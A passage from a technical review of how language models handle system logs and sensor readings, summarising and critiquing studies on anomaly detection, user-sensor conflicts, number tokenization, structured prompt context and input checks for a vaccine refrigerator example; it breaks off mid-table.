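Before looking for a cause, a system has to decide whether anything is wrong. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested this step on logs from a supercomputer (BGL), a computer cluster (Thunderbird), a cloud platform (OpenStack) and a distributed file system (HDFS). Models had to classify each sample of five consecutive log lines as normal or anomalous. Half of the samples were anomalous. The models also had to suggest a root cause, but the researchers did not score those suggestions.

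In a strictly prompt-only design, with only instructions and the log lines, Mistral-Small labeled 99.3% of the supercomputer samples, 98.7% of the file-system samples and all of the cloud samples anomalous. It therefore missed almost no real problems but raised a false alarm on nearly every normal sample. Its accuracy was 50% to 51%, about the same as random guessing.

F1, a common summary score, can hide the failure of a program that calls every sample anomalous. It is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of real anomalies caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are real). In a test where half the samples are anomalous, such a program has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, which looks respectable. If only one sample in 100 were anomalous, as might be the case in a real service, its F1 would be about 0.02.

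Averages can also hide the problem. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 called 51.8% of all samples anomalous, almost exactly the true share, but the separate results look very different. Patel and colleagues also tested the model with three similar past samples in the prompt, each labelled normal or anomalous.

| Logs | Called anomalous, no examples | Called anomalous, with examples | F1, no examples | F1, with examples |
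|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | 92.0% | 56.7% | 0.704 | 0.938 |
| Cluster | 86.0% | 58.7% | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| Cloud platform | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0.216 | 0.337 |
| File system | 11.3% | 24.0% | 0.261 | 0.342 |

Like fault-free profiles, the examples probably help by showing the model what is normal for that system. But they have to be relevant. When Patel and colleagues used the same two examples for every sample, the two main models started to miss most anomalies in the cloud and file-system logs.

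The large gains on the first two collections may be somewhat inflated, because the search excluded the sample itself but not near-copies of it, and computer logs are very repetitive. On the file-system logs, the test may have removed the evidence. Their labels apply to whole blocks of data, and a block's log lines can be far apart, so five neighbouring lines often include only some of them.

### Irrelevant text and long prompts

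Giving the model more of the logs reduces the risk of leaving out the line that shows the cause, but it also adds irrelevant text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that even meaningless padding can change a model's answers to exam questions, although some earlier research found that irrelevant text can help.

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Documents that resembled the question but lacked the answer made the models less accurate, but random documents sometimes raised accuracy, by up to about 35%.

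In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect under the original conditions, but those conditions were unusual. The models were small and old, and the prompts left out the chat template, which marks where a user's message begins and ends. The models were instructed to answer in at most five tokens, and the software cut off every reply after 15.

The researchers then used the proper template, allowed 100 tokens and dropped the five-token rule. Accuracy without the random documents improved, and the benefit of adding them disappeared for several newer models and became much weaker for Llama 3. Many of the original errors were replies that were badly formed or cut short by the original token limit.

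A short token limit could easily produce such an effect. If a model begins its reply with "According to the documents provided", it may run out of tokens before it reaches the answer, and the evaluator will mark the reply wrong. Random documents that happened to make the model answer more briefly would raise the score without helping it find the answer.

Mazuryk and colleagues tested models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on encyclopedia questions, so their results don't show how much irrelevant log text a current model can handle. In telemetry, the bigger worry is probably text that resembles an answer, such as the storage warning in the ByteDance case. An operator can measure the effect by adding real log lines from healthy components to incidents with known causes. The test should use the model's own chat template and leave room for a complete answer, and the operator should count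 cut-off replies separately from wrong diagnoses.

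## Sensor readings written as text

Unlike logs, which contain words, sensors usually produce only numbers. Writing these numbers as text can discard information that a program built for the sensor would keep. Even a complete list of readings may be in a form the model can't interpret.

### What the conversion loses

Language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. The number 347 is one token for Llama 3 but three for Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, 2026). Tokenizers often split decimals and long numbers inconsistently, according to *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). That paper rescales and rounds every value to a whole number from 00 to 99, with one token per digit. This makes the splitting regular but loses precision. Rescaling each series to its own range would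 also make a refrigerator that varied between 2 and 8 °C look the same as one that varied between 12 and 18 °C.

Tokenizers also split dates. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports examples in which the year 2034 becomes four separate digits and the Hausa month name "Oktoba" becomes three fragments.

Splitting numbers into tokens affects arithmetic, and *Say Anything but This* (2026) cites evidence that regrouping digits changes the accuracy of leading models. Baeumel and colleagues give a reason not to assume that tokens are to blame whenever a model misreads a sensor. They trained small models to add three-digit numbers and varied separately how the models received the numbers and how they wrote the answer. Models that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned reliably, however they received the numbers. The researchers concluded that the form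 of the output matters most, and a monitoring system often outputs only a word.

In their best runs, models that received single digits but wrote whole numbers got 98.9% of the sums right, compared with 85.3% for models that used whole numbers for both input and output, so the form of the input probably mattered as well.

Losing the sampling rate is worse than splitting a number awkwardly, because no model can work out the rate from the readings alone. Suppose a pulse sensor's signal peaks every 20 readings. At 31 readings per second, the heart rate is 31/20 × 60 = 93 beats per minute. At 25 readings per second, it is 75. If the prompt contains only the readings, both answers fit equally well.

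Labelling a sensor reading may not make it much easier to interpret. One standard motion dataset includes the entry "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". An engineer can work out that this is an average acceleration along one axis, but can't tell whether the person was walking without knowing what values are typical of walking.

### When the user contradicts the sensor

Suppose a smartwatch records the movements of someone walking, while the wearer writes that he is sitting at his desk. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, tested which of the two a language model follows. (They are a different group from those behind *The Illusion of Robustness* and *RobustExplain*.)

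They built 252 conflicts from four datasets. Each conflict had four possible answers, with the sensor data supporting one and the user's claim another.

| Data | Conflicts | Form in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, two datasets | 80 and 64 | 14 motion features, such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801" |
| Smart home | 48 | Timed events, such as a kitchen motion sensor switching on |
| Health | 60 | Labelled values, such as "Resting HR: 95 bpm, baseline: 65 bpm" |

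The paper's abstract mentions 576 conflicts, but that figure is the 144 activity conflicts multiplied by the four models tested.

Zhang and colleagues generated the readings from published statistics, sensor layouts and clinical reference ranges. They counted the sensor's answer as correct every time, so following the user was always an error. Real sensors drift and fail, and a wearer may lend the watch to someone else, so a real system should sometimes follow the user. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the user's own report is the better evidence for pain or tiredness.

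The main test was prompt-only. The table combines the two activity datasets.

| Model | Activity: sensor | Activity: user | Smart home: sensor | Smart home: user | Health: sensor | Health: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 90.3% | 10.4% | 83.3% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0% | 100% | 8.3% | 91.7% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-35B | 0% | 99.3% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 51.7% | 10.0% |

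For activity, the models almost always chose the user's answer. The paper gives a range of 88.8% to 100%, but the lowest rate in its detailed results is 90.0%. The 88.8% figure is 90.0% minus the 1.3% of cases in which Llama followed the sensor.

These results also suggest that token splitting wasn't the main problem. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models have tokens for whole numbers of up to three digits. Neither kind of model used the motion data.

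The models followed the user less often when the readings were easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that the problem disappeared on the health data, but they measure severity as the share of answers that follow the sensor minus the share that follow the user. Averaged over the four models, 34% of the health answers followed the sensor and 9% followed the user. The other 57% matched neither, so the models rarely followed the user but were still wrong about two-thirds of the time. The datasets also involve different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

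Qwen3-4B and Llama struggled even when they received sensor data with no conflicting claim from the user. They were right between 28.6% and 40.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice among four answers. Describing the activity result as a model weighing two sources and trusting the wrong one is therefore misleading, because only the user's sentence comes close to naming an answer. A person without a table of typical values for the motion data would probably also go with the sentence.

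Training models to be agreeable could add to the effect, but it can't be the only cause. The Llama model in this test had not been trained to follow instructions or please users, and it still chose the user's answer in nine out of ten activity conflicts.

### Measuring each source's influence

Zhang and colleagues also looked inside the models. Just before a model answers, its internal state is a list of between 2,048 and 4,096 numbers. Adding text to the prompt changes this list, but only a small part of the change can affect the choice among A, B, C and D. The Context Integration Ratio measures the size of that part:

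CIR = ‖*δ*ᵣ‖ / ‖*δ*‖

Here *δ* is the change the added text causes, excluding any part that only rescales the whole list. *δ*ᵣ is the part of *δ* that can affect the choice of answer, and the bars stand for length. A ratio of 1 means all of the change can affect the choice, and 0 means none of it can. A random change to a list of 4,096 numbers would have a ratio of about √(4/4095), or 0.031.

On the activity data, sensor readings scored between 0.027 and 0.080, and user claims between 0.066 and 0.165. The researchers describe the sensor scores as close to random, which is true of Llama's 0.027 but not of GLM-4-9B's score, which was more than twice the random level for a list of the same length. In GLM-4-9B, sensor data reached the part of the state that determines the answer, though less effectively than user claims did.

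The second measure, the Authority Alignment Index, compares the direction and strength of the two influences:

AAI = (*F*ₛ − *F*ᵤ) / (|*F*ₛ| + |*F*ᵤ|)

*F*ₛ is how strongly the sensor data shifts the model towards the sensor's answer and away from the user's, and *F*ᵤ is how strongly the user's claim shifts it the other way. The index runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the user's claim has more influence. For example, if *F*ₛ is 1 and *F*ᵤ is 9, the index is (1 − 9)/(1 + 9) = −0.8. The average over the 576 activity results was −0.805.

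Zhang and colleagues suggest using these measures to audit a system before launch, but the index leaves out any preference the model had before it received the data and any interaction between the two sources. In three of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, it pointed to the source the model followed less often. For Qwen3-4B on the health data, the index was −0.217, although the model followed the sensor in 55% of cases and the user in 15%. Counting how often the model follows each source is a more direct audit, and it also works for hosted models, whose internals an operator can't inspect.

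### Three attempted remedies

The researchers tried three remedies on two of the models: asking the model to reason step by step, describing the readings in words, and changing the model's internal state while it processed the prompt. The table shows accuracy, again with the activity datasets combined.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B, activity | Qwen3-4B, all data | Llama-3.1-8B, activity | Llama-3.1-8B, all data |
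|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.1% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 7.6% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Readings put into words | 5.6% | 15.1% | 14.6% | 15.5% |
| Internal change | 25.7% | 29.0% | 22.2% | 23.0% |

Putting the readings into words raised Llama's overall accuracy from 4.0% to 15.5%, still below the 25% expected from random choice. It didn't help Qwen3-4B overall, because losses on the smart-home and health data offset small gains on activity.

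For the separate activity datasets, the internal change raised accuracy from between 0% and 1.6% to between 21.9% and 27.5%, which is about what random choice would achieve. This is probably because the method suppresses the sensor data along with the user's claim. In the layers where the claim had the most influence, it moved the model's state most of the way back to what it would have been with only the question and the four options. When there was no conflict, the same change reduced accuracy from between 28.6% and 40.5% to between 23.0% and 29.0%.

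In another experiment, the researchers pushed the model's state towards the correct answer, which reversed 80.2% of 802 wrong choices. Random pushes of the same size reversed none. This confirms that they had found the part of the state that determines the answer, but the method can't be used to fix errors in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

An operator who sends prompts to a hosted model can use only two of the three remedies, reasoning and translation, and neither reached 25% on activity for either model. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing a plain instruction that the sensor takes priority. Such an instruction would be easy to add, but it couldn't help a model that doesn't recognise walking in the readings.

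The results are strong evidence about small open models given bare motion features, but much weaker evidence about larger models. The largest model tested has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, fewer than the smallest model in the study, so the comparison barely tests whether size helps. The study included no large hosted models. It also used template-written claims and a fixed order of answer options, both of which could affect the exact rates.

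### Daily summaries and phone data

Most people would find "4,664 steps" easier to interpret than a column of accelerations. *BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could use data like step counts to predict people's own ratings of their mood, stress and anxiety. The sensor data came from phones for mood, Fitbit wristbands for stress and both for anxiety.

In the prompt-only system, the prompt listed one or two weeks of daily values for each measurement, and the model predicted a score from them. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and reported scores. The first row is for a program that ignores the sensors and always predicts the average score in a separate set of records.

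| Predictor | Mood | Stress | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.49 | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.06 | 0.88 | 1.83 |

Every model did worse on stress and anxiety than the program that used no sensor data. When asked to explain its reasoning, Claude matched that program on stress, at 0.48, and almost matched it on anxiety, at 0.81.

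Three models beat the average on mood, but that doesn't prove they learned anything from the phone data. A model can beat the average by always guessing the most common score. Suppose people rate their mood 4 on 70 days and 3 on 30 days. Always predicting the average, 3.7, gives an error of 0.42, while always predicting 4 gives an error of 0.30. A tool-using agent in the same study did something similar with stress, predicting a score of 3 in 77% of cases, and its error was still only 0.57.

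Wu and colleagues conclude that models do better with a few meaningful summaries than with raw streams. Their most direct evidence is a second test on the anxiety data, in which they dropped everything from the phone and kept only the wristband's measurements.

| Prompt-only model | Error, phone and wristband | Error, wristband only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.17 | 1.12 |
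| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.83 | 1.31 |

All four models improved, but the best only matched the average score. When the researchers also asked for reasoning, two models improved, one stayed the same and Qwen2.5-14B got worse.

The phone data in this test consisted of daily summaries rather than a raw signal such as a pulse recording. A sample prompt lists figures such as the number of Bluetooth devices nearby and "location entropy", a measure of how evenly someone's time is spread over different places. The test therefore compares obscure summaries with familiar ones, and the prompt without phone data is also shorter. Length alone may matter, since prompt-only Qwen2.5-14B's errors grew when Wu and colleagues gave it a longer history.

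The published stress prompt lists its readings neatly but omits context needed to interpret them. It gives units for the measurements but no dates, so the model can't tell weekdays from weekends. Missing days appear as "NaN", which could mean that the wearer took the wristband off or that its battery died. One entry for sleep is 1,096 minutes, or more than 18 hours, with no indication of whether this is an error. The prompt also gives the stress scale as 0 to 5, although the participants used a scale of 1 to 5, and this mismatch may have reduced the models' accuracy.

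Without dates, a model has to count positions in a list. In one example from the anxiety data, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the person slept only 139 minutes on day 2 and had high screen use on day 10, but those values were third and twelfth in their lists. The explanation is fluent, and a clinician would have to check it against the data to notice the mistake.

### A language model reading noisy pulse signals

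The best evidence that a prompted model can use raw signals comes from *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a wristband built with less than $13 of parts for low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). Cheap sensors produce noisy signals, especially when the wearer moves, and conventional software often discards the affected segments.

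Their full system includes tools and document retrieval, but the step that reads the signals is close to prompt-only. GPT-4o mini receives four seconds of raw readings from the light sensor, the motion sensor and the thermometers. The prompt includes each sampling rate and a request for the heart rate and blood oxygen level "you think it represents".

Ahsan and colleagues compared this method with conventional processing on 1,003 segments from 22 healthy people. The conventional method was a widely used open-source program for the pulse measurements and a small neural network, trained on different motion data, for activity.

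| Measure | Conventional | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with a heart rate and oxygen value | 70.29% | 100% |
| Average heart-rate error (beats per minute) | 22.49 | 11.96 |
| Average oxygen error (percentage points) | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Activity correct (sitting, walking or running) | 32.80% | 38.48% |

The language model had smaller errors than the conventional program, even though the comparison favoured the program by counting its errors only on the segments it accepted. This is evidence that raw numbers can be useful to a language model. But the conventional program was a weak baseline, with an average error of 22 beats per minute on those segments, and the researchers don't claim that either method is the best available.

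Ahsan and colleagues distinguish coverage from accuracy, and the 100% figure measures only coverage. Although the prompt included an instruction to return "N/A" for invalid data, the model gave a number for every segment, including the roughly 300 that the conventional program rejected. The researchers don't report the model's error on those segments separately, so it is unclear whether the model recovered a heart rate from the noise or made up a plausible number.

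They also report no comparison with a constant guess. Healthy people usually have a blood oxygen level between about 95% and 100%, so always answering 97% would rarely be wrong by more than three points, and an average error of 1.39 is possible without using the signal. A constant guess could also do well on heart rate. If the true rates were spread evenly between 70 and 110, always answering 90 would give an average error of 10. On activity, the model did only slightly better than guessing among the three options, which would be right about a third of the time.

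Users may take such numbers seriously. In a four-day trial with 20 students, one participant said "My judgment is quite wrong" after the device reported a high heart rate. The trial measured the students' attitudes and understanding, not whether that reading was accurate.

Results from other studies of raw motion data conflict. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) describes an earlier system, HARGPT, whose developers reported that prompted models recognised activities from raw readings more accurately than conventional classifiers. In *SensorLM* (2025), general language models performed close to chance on activity recognition, while a model trained on sensor data did much better.

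Training can make motion data usable. *SetCon* (2026) trained a language model to take sensor data through a dedicated component instead of as written numbers. On simulated recordings, the model picked the right activity out of four in 82% of cases. The researchers also checked that the answers depended on the sensor data. On their main tests, accuracy was 59.2% with the data and 5.6% without it. When they swapped in data from another recording, the model named that recording's activity 59% of the time. Swapping pulse signals between people would show whether GPT-4o mini based its heart-rate estimates on the signal or on a typical value.

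## Giving the model structured context

Advice to "structure the context" can mean any of four changes. An operator can choose which fields go into the prompt, label them (with units, times and sources), calculate summaries in advance, or format the context in a syntax such as JSON or Markdown. Each change fixes different defects, so a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Four ways to rewrite the refrigerator record

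The clinic's program reduced its record to three times, two bare numbers, a blank and a note reading "fridge fine". The table shows changes to that record one at a time, assuming that someone switched the logger to Fahrenheit at 11:50.

| Change | Record in the prompt | Defects that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing fields | 10:00 4.8; 11:00; 11:50 unit set to Fahrenheit; 12:00 41 | The 11:00 gap. The model must also connect the 11:50 entry to the noon reading. |
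| Labelling | 10:00 4.8 °C; 11:00 no reading, cause unknown; 12:00 41 °F; staff note, time unknown: "fridge fine" | The 11:00 gap and the note. The model must also convert 41 °F. |
| Calculating a summary | Lowest 4.8 °C, highest 5.0 °C, 2 of 3 readings present; note: "fridge fine" | The 11:00 gap and the note. The summary also drops the time of the gap. |
| Changing the syntax | {"10:00": 4.8, "11:00": null, "12:00": 41, "note": "fridge fine"} | The 11:00 gap, the note and the missing units. |

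All four versions still lack the 11:00 temperature. The JSON version marks the blank clearly but does nothing about the unit. The summary depends on correct labels, since a program that averaged the readings without knowing their units would get a meaningless average of (4.8 + 41)/2 = 22.9.

Combining the changes gives a much better record:

```
Period: 10:00 to 12:00
10:00  4.8 °C (logger)
11:00  no reading, cause unknown
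12:00  5.0 °C (logger, recorded as 41 °F)
Readings present: 2 of 3
```

The model no longer has to infer a unit, convert a value or detect a blank. The clinic's template must also allow "cannot tell" as an answer, in addition to yes and no.

Chen and colleagues reduced their recommendation prompts by choosing which fields to include. The profiles of normal operation relied mostly on calculation, and putting sensor readings into words was closest to labelling.

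An operator can also choose which worked examples to include. Ronando and Inoue (2025), in *Few-Shot Optimization for Sensor Data Using Large Language Models*, prompted a model with labelled examples to detect fatigue in runners from accelerometer readings. Random examples gave an average F1 score of 59.3%. Choosing the examples numerically closest to the new reading raised it to 67.6%, and having a language model re-rank those examples raised it to 69.1%. Each average had a spread of 10 or 11 points, so the re-ranking may have added nothing, but choosing examples with a simple distance calculation seems worth trying.

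### Format and model in database queries

Syntax is the easiest of the four to change. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested it in 9,649 experiments with 11 models. In 8,401 of them, a model had to write a database query in SQL to answer a question about a retailer's data. The model worked from a schema describing the database's tables and how they connect. McMillan wrote the same schema in JSON, Markdown, YAML (indented names and values) and TOON, a compact notation designed for language models.

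Some models worked as agents that searched the schema files with tools. Others had the whole schema, about 6,000 tokens, in the prompt, so that half of the study was prompt-only. A query counted as correct if its results overlapped with the correct results by at least 90%.

In the format comparison, the agents were right 75.4% of the time with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with each of JSON and TOON. The p-value was 0.484, meaning that differences at least this large would appear in about half of such experiments even if format had no effect.

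The differences between formats were larger for some models than on average. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 1.8 points between its best and worst formats, but Llama 4 Maverick got 71% with Markdown and 51% with JSON. Each model answered the same 100 questions once per format, so a spread of several points could be chance. A 20-point spread is less likely to be. An operator using a small open model should test more than one format.

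McMillan concludes that the choice of model matters most. When models worked as agents and had to search files for the schema, the three strongest commercial models averaged 86.0% and the five open models 64.6%, a gap of 21 points. Much of that gap seems to come from searching files. With the whole schema in the prompt, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 82% and the open models 72.3%, a gap closer to 9 points. (McMillan tested the third commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, only as an agent.) Qwen3-32B scored 70.9% with the whole schema and 48.9% when it had to search for it. Switching models would therefore probably improve a prompt-only system by less than 21 points.

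A separate test used schemas of up to 10,000 tables, with the largest split into files of about 250 tables. It included only Claude models, which had to find the right parts of the schema rather than write queries, so the result doesn't show that a model can use a description of 10,000 tables in a single prompt.

Format also affected token use in ways that don't carry over to prompt-only systems. Agents used 38% more tokens on average with TOON than with YAML, even though the TOON files were about 25% smaller. One reason is that some models searched for patterns from more familiar formats and had to try again. The first version of McMillan's paper reported a much larger penalty for huge schemas, and the programmer Simon Willison repeated its figure of 740% in a summary. The revised paper reports no measurable growth in the penalty for schemas split by subject. A prompt-only system doesn't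 search, so a shorter format takes up less of the prompt.

The most useful result for monitoring concerns questions about a customer's "state", which could mean the state in the customer's home address or in the address attached to a purchase. With Markdown, 72% of models used one of these readings, compared with 33% with YAML. Claude Opus 4.5 handled the ambiguity correctly in every format. McMillan recommends writing rules that settle such ambiguities before optimising the format, and the same advice applies to a field called "temperature" with no unit.

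Otherwise, the task differs from monitoring because a schema contains no faulty or missing readings, and the database, not the model, processes the values. All four formats had the same content and labels, so the study did not compare structured with unstructured context. It supports the narrower conclusion that syntax makes little difference to strong models once the content is complete and well labelled.

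### Grouping research papers in advance

In *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) calculated structure in advance for another task, in which language models described the main areas of a research field. They reran the searches from 100 published reviews in Scopus, a database of research papers, and used an algorithm to group papers that cite the same earlier work. They then compared six ways of prompting the model.

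The descriptions were scored by matching each paper to the description it most resembled and comparing the resulting groups with the algorithm's groups. A score of 1 means identical groups, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Input to the model | Median score |
|---|---|
| Search query only | 0.05 |
| All titles and abstracts | 0.08 |
| All titles and abstracts, with a first step to select papers | 0.08 |
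| All papers, sorted into groups | 0.18 |
| All papers, sorted into groups, with a first step to select papers | 0.15 |
| Ten most strongly linked papers from each group | 0.16 |

Adding the papers to the prompt barely raised the score, but sorting them into groups more than doubled it. The prompt with ten papers scored almost as high as the one with every paper, so a program that selects papers well can make a prompt much shorter with little loss in score.

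The comparison is less fair than it looks, however, because the algorithm grouped papers by their references, while the models received only titles and abstracts. Without the groups, the models lacked the information that determined the right answer. The experiment shows that supplying a missing result helps, but not that the models were bad at organising the information they had.

The score also measures only one kind of quality. The original reviewers' own descriptions scored 0.05, no better than a model that had seen no papers, and Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez warn against treating this as a judgement of human expertise. Similarity to the reviewers' descriptions was high for all six versions. But in a small check of 25 descriptions per version, two human evaluators also preferred the versions with groups and penalised the query-only version for invented references.

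In a separate test on 20 of the reviews, the researchers added or removed the search query and an explanation of how shared references link papers. These changes affected which of the versions with groups did best, but versions with groups still generally beat those without. The researchers concluded that supplied structure matters more than wording. But the query and the explanation are also information, so the test changed the prompt's content as well as its wording. Asking for 20 or 40 papers per group instead of ten didn't consistently help.

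The result is a reason to calculate in advance anything the model can't work out from its prompt. But sorting papers is very different from monitoring a patient or a refrigerator, so we can't use the result to estimate how much a monitoring system would gain.

### Analysing body signals before the model answers

*VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested advance calculation in health monitoring, using a system that answers questions about recordings of the heart's electrical activity and of the pulse at the wrist. The language model chooses from 29 tools, which calculate values such as heart rate or check for an irregular rhythm. It then answers from their results and never receives the raw signal.

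The test had 635 questions about the current moment, such as "What is my current heart rate?", and 670 about a longer period, such as how often the rhythm had been irregular. For comparison, a prompt-only system called Health-LLM received a written summary of the signals. Every system used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash.

The researchers gave Health-LLM two kinds of summary, one with values estimated from the signals and the other with reference values from the datasets.

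| System | Current moment | Longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Health-LLM, estimated values | 49.9% | 28.2% |
| Health-LLM, reference values | 78.4% | 58.8% |
| VitalAgent | 86.0% | 55.7% |

VitalAgent did far better than the prompt-only system when that system's summary contained estimated values. When the summary contained reference values instead, the prompt-only system nearly matched VitalAgent on questions about the current moment and did slightly better on questions about longer periods. The quality of the calculated values therefore accounts for much of the difference. But a real system wouldn't have reference values, and some of the gain from them is trivial. Health-LLM got every question that asked for a current value right because the heart rate was already in the prompt.

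Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the contribution of the language model from that of the tools. They did not test a program that uses fixed rules to choose the same tools. They write that such a program might do about as well because the questions follow templates, and that their results don't show that a language model is necessary.

One of their experiments suggests that the tools are important. When the system chose tools at random, its accuracy fell to 70.1% for the current moment and 34.2% for longer periods, but it still did better than Health-LLM with estimated values.

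The researchers also simulated tool failures on 240 questions about the current moment by replacing some tool results with failure notices. They compared the full system with two reduced versions, one that did not check the results and one that checked them but could not make a new plan.

| Share of tool calls that fail | Full system | No checking | No new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
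| 15% | 78% | 75% | 78% |
| 30% | 78% | 71% | 73% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% | 67% |

Checking and replanning kept accuracy almost constant until half of the calls failed. However, each simulated failure came with an explicit notice, which made it the easiest kind to detect. The test included no silent failures, such as a tool returning a normal-looking but wrong heart rate. Zhu and colleagues also left the signals unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how the system handles noisy or missing data.

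In a second part of the study, which is closer to continuous monitoring, conventional software looked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A language model received structured summaries and could raise the urgency of an alert. Adding the model increased the number of episodes with an alert from 12 to 15 out of 47, but it also increased alerts outside known episodes from 3.4 to 3.9 an hour. The researchers found no clear net benefit. The model could not suppress alerts, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could reduce false alarms.

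### A cold-chain system with a language model on top

A cold chain keeps food or medicine refrigerated from producer to customer. In *Beyond Thresholds*, Sofat and Sodhi (2026) built a system that decides what to do when a shipment's temperature changes, and tested it mainly on simulated shipments of milk.

A model of bacterial growth, corrected by a small neural network, turns the temperature readings into four values: remaining shelf life, how fast quality is falling, the uncertainty of the estimate, and the risk of spoilage before delivery. Microsoft's Phi-4 language model receives these values along with route details and retrieved documents. It then recommends one of five actions, such as keeping the route, rerouting or changing the storage temperature, and explains its choice.

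Sofat and Sodhi's main noise test covers only the layer beneath the language model, Phi-4. That layer estimates shelf life without Phi-4, and its average error grew from 2.9 to 8.0 hours when they raised the random error in the temperature readings from 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Phi-4 did choose actions for the shipments with noisy readings, but conditions were otherwise ideal, so the right choice was to do nothing.

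The researchers tested Phi-4's choices and explanations separately. They compared each choice with the best action, which a program found by calculating the outcome of every option.

| Method | Chose the best action |
|---|---|
| Three methods that always kept the route | 90.9% |
| Full system with Phi-4 | 99.5% |
| Conventional optimisation program | 100% |
| Version without Phi-4 | 45.5% |

Removing the language model, Phi-4, reduced the score from 99.5% to 45.5%, so Sofat and Sodhi call it the decisive factor. But the version without Phi-4 also lost the neural network and used a poor set of replacement rules. Keeping the route in every case would have scored twice as high as that version, because it was the best action in 10 of the 11 test conditions. The full system's advantage over always keeping the route comes from the one remaining condition, in which Phi-4 correctly recommended changing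 the storage temperature. The conventional program made the same recommendation without a language model.

The explanations are better evidence that the language model adds something, since the optimisation program doesn't produce any. Experts judged 83% of 200 explanations correct, compared with 62% when the system retrieved no documents. The most common error was blaming one event for damage that several had caused.

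The study doesn't show whether the four values helped Phi-4, because it includes no version in which the model received the raw temperature readings. Removing the uncertainty estimate made no significant difference to the model's choices.

### What a tidy record can hide

A summary can omit the detail that determines the answer. Suppose the clinic's logger took a reading every minute, and the refrigerator spent 55 minutes at 4 °C and five at 14 °C. The hourly average is (55 × 4 + 5 × 14)/60 = 4.8 °C, well within range. Adding the highest reading would reveal the problem but not how long it lasted. Which figures to keep depends on the question, but an operator has to choose them before knowing what will go wrong.

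Choosing which fields to keep carries the same risk. Dropping the staff note did no harm here, but if staff had written "door open since 10:15" in it, a program that always removed notes would have deleted the most useful evidence about the missing hour.

Labels can also mislead. Suppose the clinic's program added "°C" to every reading without checking the logger's settings. The noon entry would become "41 °C". A bare 41 leaves open the possibility that the unit is Fahrenheit, but the false label rules it out. Similarly, a broken sensor stuck at 5 °C could produce a full set of neatly labelled readings that all look normal. A label that rules out the correct interpretation is clearly worse than no label, though none of the studies in this section tested whether models trust a false value more when it is neatly labelled.

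The cold-chain system is a realistic example. In simulated shipments with a delay at a checkpoint, its shelf-life estimates were wrong by 36 hours on average, against a reference shelf life of 84 hours. Phi-4 received each estimate as an ordinary number of hours and had no way to correct it. The error did little damage in the test because keeping the route was the right choice anyway. The uncertainty value may not reflect such an error, since Sofat and Sodhi calculated it by varying the sensor readings and the initial number of bacteria, without testing whether the neural network itself was right.

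An operator can reduce these risks by keeping the original value beside the processed one, as in the refrigerator record's "recorded as 41 °F". A person or a separate program can then find conversion mistakes.

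## Checking the input before the model answers

Labeling the input clearly doesn't correct a wrong reading in it, and models often answer even when a fact is missing. A separate program can check the input before the model receives it and block the request if it finds a problem. The system is then no longer strictly prompt-only, but the operator doesn't have to retrain or replace the model.

### Six checks in order

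The order matters because later checks depend on earlier ones. A program can't check whether 41 is a plausible temperature without the unit, and it shouldn't compare readings from two thermometers if one reading is a day old. The table applies six checks to the vaccine refrigerator, with some new faults added.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | No reading at 11:00 | A made-up reading at 11:00 | Defer to staff |
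| Types and units | 41 with no unit | 41 °F labelled as °C | Repair from the logger's settings |
| Plausible range | 41 °C | A sensor stuck at 5 °C | Set the vaccine aside until staff check it |
| Age | Yesterday's file | Old readings with new timestamps | Fetch the file again |
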